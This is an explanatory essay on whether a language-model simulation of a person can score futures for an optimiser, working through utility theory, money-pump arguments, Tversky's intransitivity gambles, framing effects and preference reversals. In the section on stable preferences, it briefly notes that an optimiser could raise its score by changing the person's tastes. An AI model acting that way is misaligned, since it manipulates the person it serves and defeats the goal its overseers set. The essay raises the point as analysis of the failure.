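# Simulated users as judges of outcomes, and whether a person's preferences form a fixed utility function

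## What it means to let a simulated user judge outcomes

A simulated user is a model that answers, acts or judges in place of a human user. The model is now usually a large language model (a program trained on a great deal of text to continue a given text) with data or instructions about the person it stands in for. Some simulated users stand for a kind of person, such as a pupil who struggles with fractions. A simulated user built from data about one particular person is a simulated individual, which much of the literature calls a "digital twin".

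Suppose a nurse called Clara is offered a research post abroad and a teaching post at her current hospital. Someone builds a simulation of her from her letters, her past decisions and a long interview, gives it an account of how the next ten years would go in each job, and asks which future is better for her. The simulation picks the research post. Clara might treat this like a friend's advice and ignore it. But someone might also give a machine the goal of bringing about whatever the simulated Clara rates highest. Whether that is sensible depends a good deal on Clara's preferences, especially on whether they form a fixed scale that a good enough copy of her could report.

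Researchers have built systems close to this. Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, asked participants for the two options in a major life decision and let them talk with photorealistic, age-progressed avatars of themselves as they might be after taking each path. The system also added an option of its own, based on the participant's goals and values. The participants still did the judging, but a proposal in medicine would shift more of it to the model. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend further training a language model on data about one patient so that, if she can no longer decide, it could predict which treatment she would have chosen.

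In medical ethics, relatives who decide for an incapacitated adult often have to follow a standard called substituted judgement, which means deciding as the patient would have. *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, an article on medical decisions for children, splits this standard into a counterfactual question (what would the patient have decided?) and a normative claim (that the right choice is the one that matches the answer). The split applies to Clara too. Even if the simulated Clara gives the answer Clara would give, that answer may not settle which future is better for her. She might prefer a job that is bad for her, or prefer it for her children's sake. Asking the model which future is "better for her" mixes a prediction of her answer with the claim that her answer is right.

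### Replacing an evaluation and defining a goal

Most simulated users help the companies and researchers who build AI assistants measure how well the assistants serve people. Studies with people are expensive, slow and hard to reproduce, so a model plays the user and rates the assistant instead. *SimulatorArena* (2025) tested how far such ratings agree with human ones in mathematics tutoring and document writing, and reports a rank correlation of 0.7 for the best simulators (1 would mean the same order throughout, 0 no relation). A simulated user of this kind often both carries on the conversation and judges how it went, roles that *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) calls interactor and evaluator. Only the evaluator role matters for Clara's case.

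In this practical use, the simulated user stands in for a measurement that researchers could also make directly. If the simulated ratings look odd, researchers can recruit people to check them. They also usually use the ratings to compare a few assistants over many conversations, so errors in different directions partly cancel.

The theoretical use is more ambitious, and it comes from work on how to give a powerful AI system a goal that its makers would not regret. Nobody can write down everything Clara cares about, so one might define the goal indirectly, as whatever a model of her would approve. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) set out an early and precise version, in which a modelled human first gets a very long time to reflect. Christiano himself did not think this version adequate. In a simple design without the reflection, the machine would use a model of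 the world to predict what each of its possible actions would lead to. It would show each predicted future to the simulated Clara, who would give it a number between 0 and 1. For each action, the machine would weight the numbers by how probable the futures are and add them up. It would then take the action with the highest total. A system that searches for the highest score in this way is an optimiser.

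A simulated Clara can judge millions of futures, while Clara herself would tire after ten, but nobody will check most of the simulation's verdicts. Suppose a thousand futures are equally good for Clara, and the simulation rates some slightly too high and others slightly too low. These errors tend to cancel in an average, but an optimiser looking for the highest rating will choose the future that the simulation overrates most. An error that barely affects a comparison of assistants can therefore determine what an optimiser does.

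The two uses overlap somewhat in practice. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), researchers train assistants in conversations with simulated users through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. During training, the simulator does more than measure the assistant, because its behaviour helps determine how the assistant learns to behave. This is still closer to the practical use, because the researchers then test the trained assistants with real people.

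### Preferences, utilities and expected utility

Giving a future a "score" assumes that numbers can represent what Clara wants. Decision theory gives exact conditions under which they can.

The definition of a utility function starts from a preference relation, which ranks options in pairs. Clara either prefers one option to the other or is indifferent between them. Indifference means that she finds the two equally good, which differs from having no view. The relation is complete if, for every pair of options, she prefers one or is indifferent. It is transitive if, whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C, and the same holds for indifference.

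A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers and equally good ones get the same number. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preference relation is complete and transitive (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Decision Theory*, 2015). Completeness means that any two options can be compared, and transitivity rules out cycles, so the options can be ranked from worst to best, with ties, and numbered in that order.

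Numbers of this kind show only the order of a person's preferences. That is too little for an optimiser, because the results of its actions are seldom certain. In the encyclopedia's example, one coin toss is between outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another is between outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss looks better. But if only the order counts, we can replace the 5 with 10 without changing anything about the person, and then the second toss looks better, with an average of 5 against 3.

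To get numbers that one can average, Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, brought in lotteries. Call the research post A and the teaching post B, and let C be the outcome in which both offers fall through and Clara stays in her present job. She prefers A to B and B to C. Set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Now ask her to choose between B for certain and a lottery that gives her A with some probability and C otherwise. If the chance of A is 95%, she takes the lottery. If it is 40%, she takes B. Somewhere in between there should be a chance at which she is indifferent. Say it is 70%, with a 30% chance of C. Then

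u(B) = 0.7 × u(A) + 0.3 × u(C) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

The sum in the middle is the lottery's expected utility, the total of each possible outcome's utility times its probability. If Clara had been indifferent at a 10% chance of A, the teaching post would have had a utility of 0.1, hardly better for her than no offer.

With these numbers, an optimiser can decide cases that the ranking alone leaves open. Suppose it can either accept the teaching post for Clara or turn it down and pursue the research post, which she has a 60% chance of getting. Accepting has a utility of 0.7 and pursuing has an expected utility of 0.6, so it accepts, although the research post is her favourite. At an 80% chance, it would pursue the research post. So for the theoretical use, a simulated Clara must be able to answer questions about gambles between futures, as well as say which of two futures she likes better.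 The real Clara rarely faces gambles in that form.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we had set u(C) = 20 and u(A) = 120, the same indifference would have put B at 90, and every decision would be the same. As with Celsius and Fahrenheit, the zero and the unit are conventions, but B lies 70% of the way from C to A on any such scale. So it is meaningless to say that one job is twice as good for Clara as another. Her 0.7 also can't be compared with a colleague's 0.7, because the colleague might love the best of the three outcomes while Clara finds it only the least dreary.

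The calculation also assumed that Clara values a lottery at its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern listed conditions on preferences between lotteries, including completeness and transitivity, and proved that anyone who meets them all chooses as though she were maximising the expected value of some utility function. We can therefore test the assumption by checking whether Clara's preferences meet these conditions.

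### Mental states or summaries of choices

Clara doesn't need to have a number in her head for any of this to work. An encyclopedia article also titled *Decision Theory* stresses that rational people merely act as if they maximised expected utility, and don't need to have the concept. This leaves open whether the preferences that the numbers represent are in her head.

*Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) describes the two main views of what a preference is. Behaviourists hold that a preference only redescribes what someone does, so "Clara prefers A to B" is shorthand for a pattern in her choices. Mentalists hold that preferences are real states that lie behind the choices, and that social scientists may infer them from behaviour much as physicists infer electrons. Dietrich and List are mentalists, as are most philosophers who work on the question. Many economists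 prefer the behaviourist view, which they call revealed preference theory.

A common objection to the behaviourists is that they cannot avoid referring to mental states, since what a choice reveals depends on what the chooser believed she was choosing. If Clara turns down the research post because she wrongly believes that it involves night shifts, we learn little from her choice about how she ranks the real post. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) grants that the behaviourist needs some mental facts to describe the options, but argues that preference itself can still be understood in terms of behaviour. This seems a fair defence of a method for economists, who mostly want to predict and explain what people buy.

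The answer matters more for a simulated user. On the behaviourist reading, completeness is almost guaranteed, because a person who has to choose will end up choosing something, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. But Clara chooses between actions, never between complete futures described in advance, so on this reading the simulated Clara's verdict is a prediction about a choice that will never take place. It is also unclear why a machine should infer what is good for her from a pattern in her choices. A mentalist can answer that her choices are evidence of what she judges to be better. But the mentalist reading makes the verdict harder to check, because a model could match all of Clara's recorded choices and still be wrong about the judgements that produced them. Completeness also becomes a substantive claim, because she may have formed no judgement about some pairs of futures.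 People who propose the simulated verdict as a goal usually have the mentalist reading in mind, whether or not they say so.

### The argument for using the verdict as a goal

The case for letting an optimiser pursue the simulated Clara's verdict rests on five assumptions.

1. Clara's preferences over outcomes, and over lotteries between outcomes, are complete and consistent.
2. They do not depend on how anyone asks for them.
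3. Asking her again returns the same preferences.
4. A simulation can reproduce them.
5. They stay fixed while the outcome unfolds.

If all these assumptions hold, a utility function represents what Clara wants, and questions can reveal it. The simulated Clara will answer them as the real Clara would, and the answers will still hold when the future arrives. An optimiser that maximises the expected score is then doing the best it can by Clara's own standards. The conclusion that it does what it ought to do also requires the normative claim that her preferences should determine what it does.

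*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar list. It objects that the usual practice of training AI systems on human rewards treats preferences as static, complete, acontextual and asocial. The first three correspond to assumptions about Clara. The argument does not obviously need the fourth, since her preferences may be shaped largely by her family and still form a ranking. The assumptions about Clara also include repeatability and copying, because a simulation has to stand in for her.

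Unless a person's preferences are complete and consistent, there is no utility function to maximise. Scores always rank two futures or tie them, so if Clara has no view on a pair, scoring them attributes to her a preference or an indifference that she does not have. If she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then u(A) would have to be greater than itself. An optimiser that compared these three futures two at a time would pick a different winner depending on the order of the comparisons.

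Clara's judgment must not depend on how the question is worded, because somebody has to choose the wording. Suppose she favours the research post when the description dwells on what she would gain by going, and the teaching post when it dwells on what she would leave behind. Her answer then depends on the wording as well as the future described, so whoever writes the description determines which post she favours. A simulated Clara can be swayed by wording both because the real Clara is and because the language model is. Earp and colleagues admit that language models are susceptible to framing, and reply that humans are as well. That is a reasonable reply if the model only has to do as well as a worried relative at a bedside. It is weaker here, because the present argument requires a single answer for the optimiser to aim at.

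Clara must have the same preferences each time she is asked, though perhaps she won't always give the same reply. AI researchers often suppose that people choose with some random error around a fixed utility function. In the most common version, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss as Boltzmann rationality, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, Clara chooses at random. At β = 5, if the research post has an expected utility of 1 and the teaching post 0.7, she would pick the research post about 82% of the time. Someone who knew β and asked her often enough could work out the 0.3 gap in utility from that percentage. The argument therefore still works if Clara's answers are noisy, but it fails if they vary because she has no settled preference, since a simulation would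 then have nothing definite to copy.

A separate requirement is that the simulation can reproduce Clara's preferences in particular. In discussing models of professionals, *Work Agents* (2026) notes that two competent analysts may read the same records and reach different conclusions, so a model can do excellent work without representing either of them. Likewise, a model might give Clara sensible career advice that does not reflect her own judgement. It might also fall back on what nurses of her age tend to want, and *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) warns about systems that substitute "patients like" someone for that person. The obvious test is to compare the model's answers with Clara's on questions it has not seen. An early prototype for predicting patients' treatment choices was up to 70.6% accurate, about as accurate as human surrogates. But an optimiser will also use the model to judge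 futures on which Clara has never given an opinion, and there the model has to be right even though nobody has checked its answers against hers.

Finally, the preferences have to remain stable, because outcomes take time. Clara judges the ten years abroad at thirty, before she has lived them, and at forty she may rank the jobs differently. If she does, "what Clara prefers" could refer to either of two utility functions, and the argument leaves open which one the optimiser should serve. If the simulation is built from Clara as she is today, the optimiser may pursue something that she will have stopped wanting. Having the simulation predict her later judgement creates another problem, because the machine's actions help to determine who she will be by then, and it could raise its score by changing her tastes. Changing preferences also complicate the medical proposal. A patient who recovers can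 say what treatment she would have wanted, but Earp and colleagues point out that her answer may differ from the one she would have given before she fell ill.

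## Whether a person's preferences are complete and consistent

The case for letting an optimiser maximise a simulated Clara's scores began with the assumption that the real Clara's preferences are complete and consistent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave "complete and consistent" a precise meaning. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) presents a modern version of their theorem with four axioms, each of which could be false of Clara.

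X ≻ Y means that Clara prefers X to Y, X ∼ Y means that she is indifferent between them, and X ≿ Y means that she prefers X or is indifferent. The letters can stand for outcomes or lotteries, and pX + (1 − p)Z is the lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. The first two axioms are the familiar conditions for a ranking, applied to lotteries as well as outcomes.

- Completeness: for all X and Y, X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X.
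- Transitivity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z for every p above 0 and below 1. Her preference survives when we mix the same chance of a third thing into both options.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, both above 0 and below 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z. No outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

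If Clara's preferences over lotteries with finitely many outcomes satisfy all four, there is a function u that gives each outcome o a number, such that

X ≿ Y exactly when Σ p_X(o) × u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o) × u(o).

Here p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o in lottery X, and the sums run over all outcomes.

The theorem does not prove that anyone's preferences have this structure, and many people's seem not to. The economist Maurice Allais devised an example, which Gustafsson gives in dollars. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If the utility of getting nothing is 0, the first preference requires u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m) + 0.89 × u($1m), which simplifies to 0.11 × u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m). The second requires 0.10 × u($5m)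 > 0.11 × u($1m), so no utilities can satisfy both.

Allais aimed his example at independence. Completeness and transitivity matter even more for Clara, because any ranking depends on them.

### Two careers, neither of them preferred

In a variation of Clara's story, she thinks about the research post (A) and the teaching post (B) for weeks and ends up preferring neither. The hospital then adds $500 a year to the teaching salary. Clara prefers this improved post (B+) to B, since it is the same job with more money. If she were indifferent between A and B, transitivity would commit her to preferring B+ to A as well. But she still prefers neither, because $500 a year is far too little to settle a choice between two such different lives. So she was not indifferent between A and B, and it would be a mistake to record her lack of preference as a tie.

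Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Gustafsson calls Clara's condition a preferential gap, meaning that neither A ≿ B nor B ≿ A holds. He says a gap differs from indifference because it persists through small changes to the options, and argues that without some such difference the distinction would have no practical content.

The argument fails if Clara lacks a ranking only because she hasn't finished thinking. On Gustafsson's account, a preference is a disposition to rank two options if one compared them, much as a calculator can add two numbers without having stored their sum. Clara therefore has a gap in her preferences only where she would compare two options and still fail to rank them. The futures she has never considered are not automatically gaps. To an observer, a gap can look much like an unfinished comparison.

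Suppose she has finished. Philosophers disagree about how to describe her condition, though they mostly discuss which option is better rather than which one somebody prefers. Their dispute also applies to Clara's preferences if those are judgements about what is better for her. Joseph Raz took cases like hers as the mark of incomparability, meaning that neither job is better, they are not equally good, and no other comparison holds between them. Ruth Chang thinks that another comparison does hold, which she calls parity. Her argument starts from a dreadful research post, badly paid and in a failing laboratory, that is plainly worse than the teaching post. This post could be improved a little at a time until it matched the one Clara was offered. Chang finds it implausible that one small improvement could make two comparable jobs incomparable. So Clara's two jobs must be comparable, although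 neither is better and they are not equally good.

Arguments by small steps are unreliable when they use vague words. Removing one hair, for example, never seems to make a man bald. John Broome explains the whole phenomenon by the vagueness of "better than". On his view, for some pairs of jobs it is neither true nor false that one is better. The first premise of the small-improvement argument, that neither job is better, is then not strictly true.

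Broome's reading is attractive because it needs no new relation between the jobs. But who is right matters little for scoring them, because none of the three views would let us record a tie. Raz would say that there is no ranking to report, Chang that the jobs are comparable in a way that a number line can't represent, and Broome that many rankings fit equally well.

A gap also prevents the lottery method from giving a single utility. The method gave the teaching post a utility of 0.7 because Clara was indifferent at a 70% chance of the research post. But she might take the lottery whenever the chance is above 85%, take the teaching post whenever it is below 50%, and have no preference in between. Every utility from 0.5 to 0.85 would then fit her answers about equally well, so a set of utility functions would represent her better than a single one. Gustafsson reports a case of this kind from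 the economist Robert Aumann, comparing a cup of cocoa with a lottery between coffee and tea.

### Tversky's gambles

Failures of transitivity look more like mistakes than gaps do, and for decades psychologists had a standard piece of evidence that people make them. In 1969 Amos Tversky asked people to choose repeatedly between five gambles. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, later repeated the experiment with the prizes converted to 2007 dollars:

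| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $28.00 |
| b | 8/24 | $26.60 |
| c | 9/24 | $25.20 |
| d | 10/24 | $23.80 |
| e | 11/24 | $22.40 |

The chance of winning differs by only about four percentage points between neighbours in the list. Someone might ignore such a small difference and choose the bigger prize, so that she prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. But when she compares a with e, the difference in chances is too large to ignore, and she picks e. *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs* uses a rule of this type, called a lexicographic semiorder, to illustrate how intransitive preferences could arise.

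Tversky started with 18 volunteers and kept eight who had seemed prone to cycles in a preliminary test. Each of the eight chose between the gambles in all ten pairs 20 times, with other gambles in between to keep them from remembering their answers. Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if the person picked it in most trials. By this definition, he found cycles within individuals and concluded that people can have intransitive preferences.

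Regenwetter and colleagues object to the definition. They describe a professor who meets her student three times a week, always at whichever of two proposed places is nearer to her classroom that day. From nearest to farthest, the order is alumni centre, library, coffee shop on Monday; library, coffee shop, alumni centre on Wednesday; and coffee shop, alumni centre, library on Friday. Over many weeks, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. Her ranking is consistent on any given day, and the cycle appears only when her choices are pooled across days.

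If every choice comes from some transitive ranking, even one that changes from day to day, the probabilities of choice must still satisfy

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

The professor passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A colleague picks x over y 90% of the time, y over z 90% of the time and x over z 70% of the time. He fails, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, even though his choices look much more consistent than the professor's.

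Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight participants. Six violated the inequality at least once, but the violation was statistically significant for only one of them and borderline for another (p = 0.05). In their own experiment, 18 unscreened students each made 818 choices across Tversky's set of gambles and two others. One student violated the inequalities significantly, in two of the three sets, which is no more than chance would produce across so many tests.

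Tversky's experiment therefore no longer proves that people have cyclic preferences, but transitivity isn't established either. Someone who chooses by tossing a coin passes the test easily, because 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is well below 1. Regenwetter and colleagues admit that a mixture of intransitive preferences might fit the same data. Replications have also had mixed results. *Risky decision making* lists several that did not reproduce Tversky's pattern. In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor reviewed six replications and fitted a model that allows cycles. They report a very good fit to most individuals' choices, many of which violate the majority version of transitivity in the way the model predicts.

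*Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) describes this way of saving transitivity as assuming that a person samples at random from a mixture of preferences for each choice. If Clara does that, she is transitive at every moment, but she has no single ranking for a simulation to copy. These participants also had to pick a gamble every time, so the method guaranteed complete answers. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend that future studies avoid forced choice.

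### Paying to end up where one started

Perhaps Clara ought to have complete and transitive preferences, whether or not she does. The usual argument is that people without them can be caught in a money pump, a series of trades that leaves them with what they started with and less money. In Gustafsson's story, a dean in 1955 has offered you a full professorship at $5,000 (A). You prefer it to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), and you prefer that to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C), because each time the higher rank outweighs a small loss of pay. But C pays so much more than A that you prefer C to A. The dean lets you swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, if you pay him $20 each time. You then have your first contract back and are $60 poorer.

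If you know the dean's plan, you can foresee that taking B will only lead you to pay for A again, and you can avoid that by taking C and stopping there.

A different series of offers gets around foresight. The dean announces that you can pay $20 now, keep A and hear no more offers. If you refuse, he will offer you B in exchange at no charge. If you refuse that too, he will offer you C, and if you turn down C as well, you keep A for nothing. You reason backwards. At the last offer you would take C, because you prefer it to A. At the offer before it, you are therefore really choosing between B and C, and you would take B. So your choice now is between B and A less $20, and you pay the $20. The argument against your preferences has these premises:

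1. You prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.
2. You prefer A to B by enough that you would rather have A less $20 than B.
3. You know all the offers in advance and take your own later choices into account.
4. At each offer, only the options still open to you matter.
5. It is irrational to pay for something that you knew you could keep for free.
6. If preferences force someone to do something irrational in any possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

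Cyclic preferences are therefore irrational. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) notes that some earlier money pumps also assumed that you would keep trusting your own rationality after an irrational step. The argument with the dean's new offers doesn't need that assumption, because you accept the first offer and the dealing ends.

Transitivity also rules out milder patterns, such as preferring A to B and B to C while being indifferent between A and C. Gustafsson turns this pattern into a full cycle by taking a dollar off A. You then prefer C to A less $1, and if a dollar matters little enough to you, you still prefer A less $1 to B. Since you also prefer B to C, the dean can exploit you again.

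Completeness needs a more devious pump, because someone with a gap isn't eager to swap. Suppose Clara holds the research post, and her gap between it and the teaching post survives the loss of $100 or $200 on either side. She hears in advance that she will get these offers, each one only if she refuses those before it:

1. Pay $100, keep the research post, and hear no more offers.
2. Pay $200 and keep the research post.
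3. Swap it for the teaching post at no charge.
4. Swap it for the teaching post and pay $100. If she refuses this too, she keeps the research post for nothing.

Clara has no preference between the options at the last offer, so she might choose either. At offer 3 she can have the teaching post for free, or go on and end up with either the research post or the teaching post less $100. Going on can't bring her anything she prefers to the free teaching post, and it might bring her something worse. Gustafsson adds a principle of precaution, under which it is irrational to go on in such a case. She would therefore accept offer 3, which means that at offer 2 she would be choosing between the research post less $200 and the teaching post, and again she might choose either. Refusing offer 1 could therefore cost her $200 instead of $100 and can't lead to anything she prefers, so by the same principle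 she pays the $100, even though she could have kept the research post for free. If only the options still open matter, and it is irrational to have preferences that force one to pay for what one could keep for free, then the gap in Clara's preferences is irrational.

### Refusing the trades

Clara could refuse to pay anybody for anything. Gustafsson answers that if she really prefers one job to another, there must be some amount, however small, that she would give up to have it. She might also say that "A less $20, when I could have had A for free" is a worse outcome than "A less $20". He replies that once the chance to keep A is gone, it is a sunk cost, and that it makes no sense to care about it for its own sake. If she revises her preferences to avoid the loss, he takes that as a concession that her original preferences were flawed. For the same reason, he isn't troubled by evidence that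 real people don't let themselves be money-pumped repeatedly.

A more promising reply is that Clara can take her earlier choices into account. She plans to keep what she has and refuses every offer. Gustafsson has a good answer to this reply if Clara's preferences are cyclic. At the dean's last offer she prefers C to A, so she must act against her preference at that moment to keep to her plan.

This answer is not available when Clara's preferences have a gap. At offer 4, she can reason that she just turned down the teaching post when it was free, so she won't pay $100 for it now. Refusing goes against none of her preferences, and she keeps the research post without paying anything. Gustafsson grants that his pump would fail if rationality required her to stick to such a plan, but he denies that it does. Because the teaching post is no longer free, he sees nothing irrational in her paying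 $100 for it.

But Clara doesn't seem to need a requirement if she knows herself well enough to be sure that she will refuse. Gustafsson replies that his argument makes no assumption about what she expects to do. He thinks it is irrational for her to go on even if she is certain, and right, that she will come to no harm. That is hard to believe, and it makes the pump against gaps much weaker than the pump against cycles. *Money Pump with Foresight* goes further and questions whether being open to exploitation must prove irrationality, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that rational agents need not comply with expected utility theory.

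### A number where there is no preference

Even if every money pump argument worked, the arguments would show only that Clara should rank the two jobs, not which one she should put first.

A simulated Clara that has to score the jobs will attribute to her at least one preference she doesn't have, however much information it has about her. Giving A and B the same score doesn't avoid this. Clara prefers B+, the teaching post with the extra $500, to B, but she has no preference between A and either of them. An accurate simulation must therefore score B+ higher than B. If it scores A no higher than B, then A also scores lower than B+, which implies that Clara prefers B+ to A. If it scores A higher than B, the scores imply that she prefers A to B.

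If it gives the research post 0.71 and the teaching post 0.70, the optimiser turns down the teaching post on Clara's behalf. It would do the same if she actually preferred the research post by that much, because the two scores would be identical.

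## How preferences depend on the way the question is asked

Getting a verdict from the simulated Clara means asking her a question, and every question has a wording, a form of answer and a set of options. The case for using her verdict as a goal assumed that none of these affects what she prefers. We can split that assumption into three invariances.

- Description invariance: Clara has the same preference between two options under every accurate description of them.
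- Procedure invariance: choosing between options, rating them and putting a price on them all reveal the same ranking.
- Menu invariance: whether Clara prefers A to B does not depend on what else she could have.

If one of these invariances fails, Clara's preferences are context-dependent, meaning that what she says she prefers changes while the outcomes stay the same. The invariances are not among von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but they are built into the notation. "A ≻ B" doesn't include how the question was worded, what form the answer took or whether there was a third option. If Clara's preferences vary with these things, there is no single relation for the axioms to apply to.

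### Lives saved and lives lost

The best-known test of description invariance uses an imaginary epidemic. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 students to suppose that a disease was expected to kill 600 people. Program A would save 200 of them. Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose A. Another 155 students read the same story with the programs described in terms of deaths. Under program C, 400 people would die. Under program D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose C, although C is the same program as A.

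Each student saw only one version, so the experiment could not show any individual student switching. But if the two groups were alike, 72% of people would choose the certain option when they read about lives saved, and at most 22% would choose it under both wordings. At least half would therefore change their choice with the wording.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life saved or lost counts for a little less than the one before. Saving 200 people therefore seems more than a third as good as saving 600, so the certain option looks attractive. Likewise, 400 deaths seem more than two thirds as bad as 600, so the gamble looks more attractive.

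David Mandel, a psychologist, offered a less troubling explanation. Readers might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. A would then be better than C, so preferring it would not be inconsistent. Joe and Leif (2013) tested this with precise wording in *Exactly*, a post on the blog Data Colada, and found that the framing effect persisted.

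The effect is smaller than it first seemed. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014 with 6,271 people in 36 samples (*Investigating Variation in Replicability*). The difference between the wordings was significant in the expected direction in 86% of the samples. The standardised effect size was 0.60, compared with 1.13 in the original. That corresponds to a gap of a little under 30 percentage points, compared with the 50 that Tversky and Kahneman found. So the wording would change the answers of at least a quarter of people, while a majority might answer the same way under both.

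People's answers may depend on the wording even when the matter is serious. In *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, Gaines (2025) put a version of the problem about reopening the economy to 1,000 Americans in the autumn of 2020. Answers to the two wordings differed by about 5 points, which was not significant. But he had accidentally made it easier to see that the options had the same expected number of deaths, which may have reduced the gap. Of 11 other estimates of the wording effect from that year, most were at least as large as Klein and colleagues' result, though none matched the original. Among Gaines's respondents who knew someone who had died of COVID, the gap was about 20 points. That group was too small for the difference to be significant, but the result doesn't suggest that people who care more are less affected by the wording.

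Wording also affects choices between gambles, which the lottery method uses to measure Clara's utilities. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's tests, where one participant in ten played for real money, 81 people chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, and 42% chose the $30 gamble. Another 85 people considered a two-stage game with a 75% chance of ending at the first stage with nothing. If the game continued, they would get either $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45, whichever they had chosen before it began. The overall chances were the same as in the first version, because 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20, but 74% chose the $30 option. Describing the lottery in two stages might therefore change the measured utility of Clara's teaching post.

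Sometimes we can tell which answer was the mistake. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions together, and 73% chose a certain gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a certain loss of $750. Combined, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether they win or lose. When 86 other people saw the options already combined, all of them chose the better pair.

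Economists who want to treat context effects as mistakes and correct them can point to cases like this. The epidemic is harder to treat that way, because we can't tell from the answers whether a person's real attitude to risk is the one she shows when she reads about survivors. Clara's careers raise the same problem, because whoever describes the ten years abroad has to decide whether her present life is the baseline, and can't decide that from facts about the job.

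### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Procedure invariance fails in a way that economists found harder to accept. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, built pairs of bets with nearly equal expected value. One, the P bet, offers a high probability of a modest prize. The other, the $ bet, offers a lower probability of a large one. In one pair, the expected values are

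P bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95

$ bet: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

Participants first said which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and gave the lowest price they would accept for each. Suppose someone chooses the P bet, but asks $3.90 for it and $7.50 for the $ bet. Her prices imply that she finds the P bet as good as $3.90 and the $ bet as good as $7.50. Since she prefers the P bet to the $ bet, transitivity implies that she prefers $3.90 to $7.50.

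These prices are invented but typical. In the first experiment, participants' asking prices averaged 7 cents below the expected value for P bets and $3.56 above it for $ bets. The percentages below are shares of all the pairs participants judged.

| Participants and method | Chose the P bet, priced the $ bet higher | Chose the $ bet, priced the P bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, imaginary selling prices | 42.5% | 3.1% |
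| 66 students, imaginary buying prices | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| 14 students, selling prices, bets played for money | 32.1% | 4.8% |

Carelessness would produce reversals in both directions. Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out what the data would look like if the same true preference lay behind both tasks and participants sometimes made mistakes. Let p be the probability that someone truly prefers the P bet, and let choosing and pricing have different error rates. The frequencies in the table then determine p(1 − p). That product cannot exceed 0.25, its value at p = 0.5, but all three experiments required a larger value.

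The pattern makes sense if people use the information differently in the two tasks. Someone naming a price starts from the prize, which is already in dollars, and adjusts downwards too little for the chance of losing. Someone choosing between bets has no such starting point. The second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this account. The larger the $ bet's prize was relative to the P bet's, the more often people priced the $ bet higher (a correlation of 0.55), but this ratio was almost unrelated to which bet they chose (−0.03). The possible losses strongly affected which bet people chose, but not which one they priced higher.

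After the third experiment, the experimenter tried to talk 11 of the 14 participants out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more changed an answer only after he explained a money pump, in which he could sell them the $ bet at their own high price, swap it for the P bet they said they preferred, buy that back at their low price and begin again. Two refused to change anything and insisted that their answers were what they really felt. One student who had reversed said the value of the $ bet had changed for him because "it wasn't being compared with something."

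The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the psychologists had been careless. According to the abstract of *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they designed their experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They used stronger incentives and stricter controls, but the preference reversals persisted.

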